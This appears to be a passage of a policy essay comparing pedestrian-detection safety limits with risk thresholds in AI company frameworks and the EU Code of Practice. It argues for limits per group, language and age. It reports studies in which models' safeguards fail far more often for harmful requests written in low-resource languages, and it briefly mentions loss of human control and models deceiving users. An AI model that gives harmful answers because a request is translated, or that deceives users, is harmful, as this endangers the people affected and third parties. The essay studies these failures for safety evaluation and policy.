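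A regulator could avoid part of this problem by measuring how far from a mannequin a car starts braking. It could test the car on a track with an adult mannequin, then repeat the run with a child mannequin in the same place. Suppose this distance varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 metres, and the two mannequins are equally easy to detect. About 50 runs with each would give an 80% chance of ruling out, with 95% confidence, that the car starts braking more than 2 metres closer to the child than to the adult. The clothes, poses and backgrounds would need to vary across runs.

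The size of the limit should depend on the harm. If a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes as hard as in the earlier calculation but starts 1 metre too late, it hits the child at about 15 km/h. Honda told NHTSA that severe or fatal injury was highly unlikely below that speed. A regulator who accepted Honda's view could allow 1 metre, while NHTSA's rule against any contact allows none. Either limit would apply to the child directly. A limit on the difference between child and adult would be useful as well, but it could not replace the direct limit.

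Such a test would take more preparation for some groups than for others. The child mannequin already exists, so NHTSA could use it in the 11 adult conditions once it had shown that the tests were practicable, as American law requires of vehicle standards. To test for differences by skin tone, laboratories could paint otherwise identical mannequins in measured colours, which is simpler than recruiting volunteers. Tests for wheelchair users would need a new standard mannequin, and probably several designs of wheelchair, because Mask R-CNN's score for wheelchair users fell sharply in X-World when the wheelchairs were unfamiliar.

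A track limit would still leave out most of what happens on a street, including how often children run out and how fast the car is going when they do. The UN approach can cover these through the safety case and in-service reports. An approval authority could combine the two: the car would have to pass the same track tests with every mannequin, and the developer would have to argue, with data from its own routes, that the remaining risk to children is acceptable. The authority could also require the developer to repeat the track tests after each software update that changes detection or braking.

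## What follows for deciding which AI risks to accept?

Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, now write safety cases too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to proposals that cited nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles as precedents. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have drafted templates for such cases.

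As with pedestrian detection, a developer can't tell from an average how one of these models treats a small group. It is less clear which groups a developer should test, or whether separate limits for each group make sense for a risk that threatens everyone.

### How developers and regulators set the limits

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers "systemic" risks, which come from the most capable models and could significantly affect the whole European market. Developers who sign must always consider four of these:

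- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- large-scale cyberattacks
- loss of human control over a model
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

For each of the four, the developer defines measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the current model has not reached. The developer also adds a safety margin and explains why these criteria keep the risk acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer may not proceed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers decide for themselves how much risk to accept, but must do so in advance. They therefore can't loosen a limit just before a launch.

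OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, follows this pattern. A model falls in the second of the framework's three tiers for biological and chemical threats if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI compares test results with the tiers and then makes what it calls a holistic judgment. The severe harms it considers include more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident.

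Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model has reached none of the listed capability levels. If the model has reached a level that involves misuse, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model and what other public models can already do. The most serious levels also require a safety case. Google wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation".

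Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to separate policies. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report that assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. This assessment resembles a positive risk balance, since both compare totals.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) included a simpler limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes it as "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". The post calls xAI's thresholds nearly meaningless as evidence of safety. xAI has since published a new framework, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which sorts tests by model behaviour, such as a tendency to deceive users.

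None of these acceptance criteria depends on who would bear the harm. The EU code mentions groups only at earlier stages. It lists non-discrimination and public mental health among the subjects a developer should draw on when looking for risks, and it suggests consulting people about effects on vulnerable groups. The code doesn't require the developer to turn any of this information into a separate limit when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

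A developer could add one, because the code allows other kinds of criteria for risks outside the compulsory four. But a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced models, and weak safeguards in Swahili would probably not count, since much smaller models have them too. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework has a similar restriction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts only if it meets five criteria, including that the danger is novel. A familiar harm that falls mostly on one group might never qualify.

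The thresholds can also favour some victims over others. A cyberattack that cost 2,000 rich households $500,000 each would reach OpenAI's figure of $1 billion, but one that cost 100,000 poor households $5,000 each, perhaps all their savings, would reach only half of it. The words "single incident" also leave out 51 people who each die after a separate conversation with a chatbot. OpenAI gives these figures as examples of severe harm, so it could still count such cases as severe on other grounds.

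Company frameworks also influence the law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the EU. If companies leave differences between groups of people out of their criteria, legislators may do the same.

### The BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader kind of safety case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument addresses safety alongside other ethical issues, such as privacy and equity, and acknowledges trade-offs between them. An integrated argument connects the social, ethical and technical claims so that a reviewer can trace each to the others. A grounded argument follows established safety practice, for example by considering where people use the system.

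The proposal covers narrow systems, such as a pedestrian detector, and general-purpose models. It builds on two templates already described, PRAISE for the ethical questions and SACE for the behaviour of the whole system. For a chatbot, the developer would therefore list the people affected and record what each group gains and risks. Under a company framework, the developer usually starts instead from the model's capabilities and considers how much damage they could do.

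The BIG argument gives the distribution of harm a place in the safety case, but it doesn't set an acceptable rate of harm. Someone still has to decide, for example, how often a chatbot may give a dangerous answer to a 14-year-old. The argument would at least make that question harder to leave out, because a reviewer would see an equity claim with no support.

### Safeguards in less-resourced languages

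Average safety scores can hide worse results for some groups, and the clearest evidence comes from differences between languages. Models get much of their safety training in English. Researchers call a language low-resource if there is little digital text in it for models to learn from.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes two early results. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that the safeguards of GPT-4, then a leading model, failed for under 1% of harmful requests in English and 79% in low-resource languages. The 79% counts every request the model answered in at least one of several languages, so the rate for any single language was lower. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to lead to harmful content, even when users had no bad intentions.

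A newer test found a much smaller gap. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, responded to the same 75 harmful requests in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English. It gave unsafe answers to 35 of the 375 requests (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The rate ranged from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali.

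These numbers are small. Swahili had eight unsafe answers where English had none. If the model were equally safe in both languages, a result this one-sided would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The evidence for Tagalog is weaker, because its result of five against none would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Some of the labels are also uncertain. For example, the 24% rate for Yoruba in one part of the test rests on six answers that software classified as unsafe and no Yoruba speaker checked.

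The paper suggests that two more years of multilingual safety training may explain why the gap is so much smaller than in 2023. That is plausible, but the two experiments tested different models and counted failures differently. The result is also weak evidence about the much larger models that most people use today.

The rate for each of the five languages other than English exceeded 5%, the limit in xAI's 2025 framework. But if nine in ten requests were in English, the overall rate would be 0.9%. The overall rate would stay below 5% as long as no more than about half of all requests were in the other five languages.

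*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, finds that safety weaknesses consistently increase as language resources decrease. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers a possible reason, based on a comparison of how models represent harmful requests internally. Within a language, models represented literal translations and culturally adapted versions similarly, but both were only weakly connected to the patterns that represent harm in English. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove that this weak connection makes the models less safe.

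Translated tests can miss some detection errors. Some developers add a guard model, a separate program that checks messages for harmful content. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes one that covers 17 languages and another that covers 119, but the multilingual training data relies heavily on machine translations from English. If people in another culture express a threat differently, it may be absent from both the training data and the test.

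Poor fluency can also distort the scores. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that tests of free-form answers often count basic grammatical failure as safety. A model that responds to a dangerous request with gibberish hasn't helped anyone, but that doesn't show that its safeguards work. If a newer version is more fluent, its answers could be more dangerous even with the same safeguards.

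Age and mental distress are harder to test than language, because a message rarely shows the writer's age or state of mind. An adult tester can pretend to be a distressed teenager, but may not write like one. Real conversations would be better evidence, but a developer who used them would have to guess users' ages or collect sensitive information. A person's distress may also emerge only over many messages, so a test that uses single questions would miss some of the most serious cases.

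### A hypothetical limit on harmful answers

This example and its numbers are invented. A chatbot receives 100,000 messages a month to which a bad answer could hurt the person asking, such as messages about self-harm or medicine doses. The developer has set a 5% limit on harmful answers.

| Users | Messages | Harmful answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults writing in English | 80,000 | 1,600 | 2% |
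| Under-18s writing in English | 14,000 | 560 | 4% |
| Adults writing in a low-resource language | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| Under-18s writing in a low-resource language | 1,000 | 450 | 45% |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 3,610 | 3.6% |

The chatbot passes. If the developer broke down the results by age alone, the rate of harmful answers would be 6.7% for under-18s, which looks like a minor problem. By language alone, the rate would be 24% in the low-resource language. The developer would have to break down the results by both age and language to see that nearly half of the answers to the youngest users in that language are harmful.

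Suppose the developer has time for one improvement before the launch. Halving the rate for adults who write in English would prevent 800 harmful answers a month, and halving it for under-18s who write in the low-resource language would prevent 225. A developer who looks only at the total would choose the first, although the rate for that group is already well below 5%. If the limit were 5% for each group, the developer would have to work on the low-resource language.

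The developer could reduce the danger before improving the model. For messages about self-harm in the low-resource language, the chatbot could show a fixed text written by a native speaker, with a local helpline number.

### Where the comparison with vehicles breaks down

A detector that misses a child endangers that child, whereas a weak AI safeguard may endanger someone other than the user. If a chatbot gives a Bengali speaker bad medical advice, the user suffers, but if it helps someone writing in Bengali to build a weapon, the victims could be anyone. Protection against this kind of misuse is only as strong as the safeguards in the least protected language, so even a developer who cared only about total harm would have a reason to test each language separately.

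If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, each person faces the same risk from it, and no group's risk is above the average. Limits on individual risk would still be a poor guide to whether that risk is acceptable. HSE's upper limit for risks imposed on the public is 1 in 10,000 a year. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing all 8 billion people would meet that limit, but it equals an expected 800,000 deaths a year. The probability of such a catastrophe needs its own, much stricter limit.

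People who face the same risk from AI can benefit from it unequally. A shareholder in an AI company, or a patient whose illness AI helps to cure, gets something in return for the risk, while a farmer who never uses AI may get very little. Porter and colleagues' rule that no group may bear only risk would apply to the farmer even if everyone's risk were identical. Anthropic compares costs and benefits from the perspective of the world at large, which doesn't show whether each group benefits.

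The farmer has not agreed to the risk either. Pedestrians haven't agreed to driverless cars, but they can at least ask their city or national government to restrict them. Someone in a country with no large AI developer has little influence over a limit that a company abroad sets for itself. It would be better to give more people a say in the limit, for instance through international rules, because separate limits for each group wouldn't solve this problem.

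Most of the disasters covered in company frameworks would not kill everyone. A cyberattack on hospitals would mainly harm the sick, and an engineered disease might be deadliest for the old or for people without access to a vaccine. But a developer can rarely predict who the victims would be, so a numerical risk limit for each group would be guesswork. It seems more realistic to check whether safeguards and emergency plans leave out an obvious group.

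For everyday harms, it is hard to decide who belongs to which group. Some traits last for years, such as being a child, or are visible in a photograph, such as using a wheelchair. But someone may be suicidal for only one evening, a teenager may claim to be 25, and many people switch between languages within a conversation. A developer can start with groups it can identify fairly well, such as speakers of each language, and search reports of serious harm to find other groups.

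Exposure is harder to measure too. xAI points out that it is hard to anticipate every way the public might use a model, and that outsiders see little of what goes wrong because most use is private. A crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, whereas a bad answer may leave only a conversation on somebody's phone, and the harm may come weeks later. Without knowing the number of risky conversations in each group, a developer can measure how often answers are harmful but not how many people they hurt.

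A vehicle's safety case can also rely on a defined operating domain, which a general-purpose model lacks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, note that engineers already use these models in medical chatbots and to explain the decisions of automated vehicles. They warn that such models can be too complex for assurance methods designed for a specific context. The company that trains a model might supply test results for each language, but the hospital that deploys it knows who the patients are, so each would have to contribute part of the argument about groups.

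Chatbots, on the other hand, are much easier to test. A car company can't arrange millions of encounters between cars and children, but a chatbot developer can send its model thousands of messages in an afternoon. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful answers in one language is below 5%, it would need 59 independent test messages without a failure. For 119 languages, that comes to about 7,000 messages. Most of the cost would be paying speakers of each language to write realistic messages and judge the answers. A lack of data is therefore a weaker excuse for a chatbot developer than for a car company.

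### Would separate limits cost lives?

The main case against separate limits is that they could delay systems that save lives overall. Suppose a medical chatbot would prevent 1,000 deaths a year among speakers of major languages. In one low-resource language, its bad advice would cause 10 deaths a year, and fixing this would take six months. If the developer postponed the whole launch, about 500 people would die who could have lived, and the delay would prevent only five deaths. (These numbers are invented too.)

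Competition could make a delay more harmful. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others released models with weak safeguards, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace of development. Its argument is about catastrophic risks, but a company could use the same reasoning against limits for groups.

The simplest reply is that the developer doesn't have to postpone the whole launch. Unlike a car, which can't avoid meeting children, a chatbot can decline to give medical advice in one language while giving it in others. The 500 people would then get their help on time.

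Speakers of the low-resource language would still have to wait, and they may have fewer doctors to ask. If the chatbot would prevent 60 deaths a year among them and cause 10, withholding it for six months would result in 25 more deaths than releasing it. A fixed limit on harmful answers could therefore hurt the people it is meant to protect. It would be better to compare the group's risk with and without the chatbot. If the chatbot prevents 60 deaths and causes 10, the developer should release it and keep improving it as long as improvements are reasonably practicable. If it prevents 5 and causes 10, the developer should hold it back in that language only.

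This test is more lenient than an equal limit for every group, so it would let a developer offer one group a much worse product indefinitely, as long as the product was better than nothing. ALARP would limit this somewhat but, as with wheelchair users, it protects small groups less. A deadline for bringing every language within the same limit would help.

The argument about competition is weaker here than against a full pause. Developers can run language tests while other work continues, and a company is unlikely to lose its lead because it restricted medical advice in a few languages. If a regulator required the same tests from every developer, none would fall behind. Anthropic thinks the best approach is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

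The objection is more serious for open models, which anyone can download and change. Once such a model is public, its developer can't switch off medical advice in one language, so protecting one group may mean delaying the model for everyone. The choice then resembles the one between Fleet A and Fleet B, where the fleet that is safer for children causes more deaths in total. A company shouldn't make that choice alone, because it profits from an early release and the people at risk have no part in the decision.
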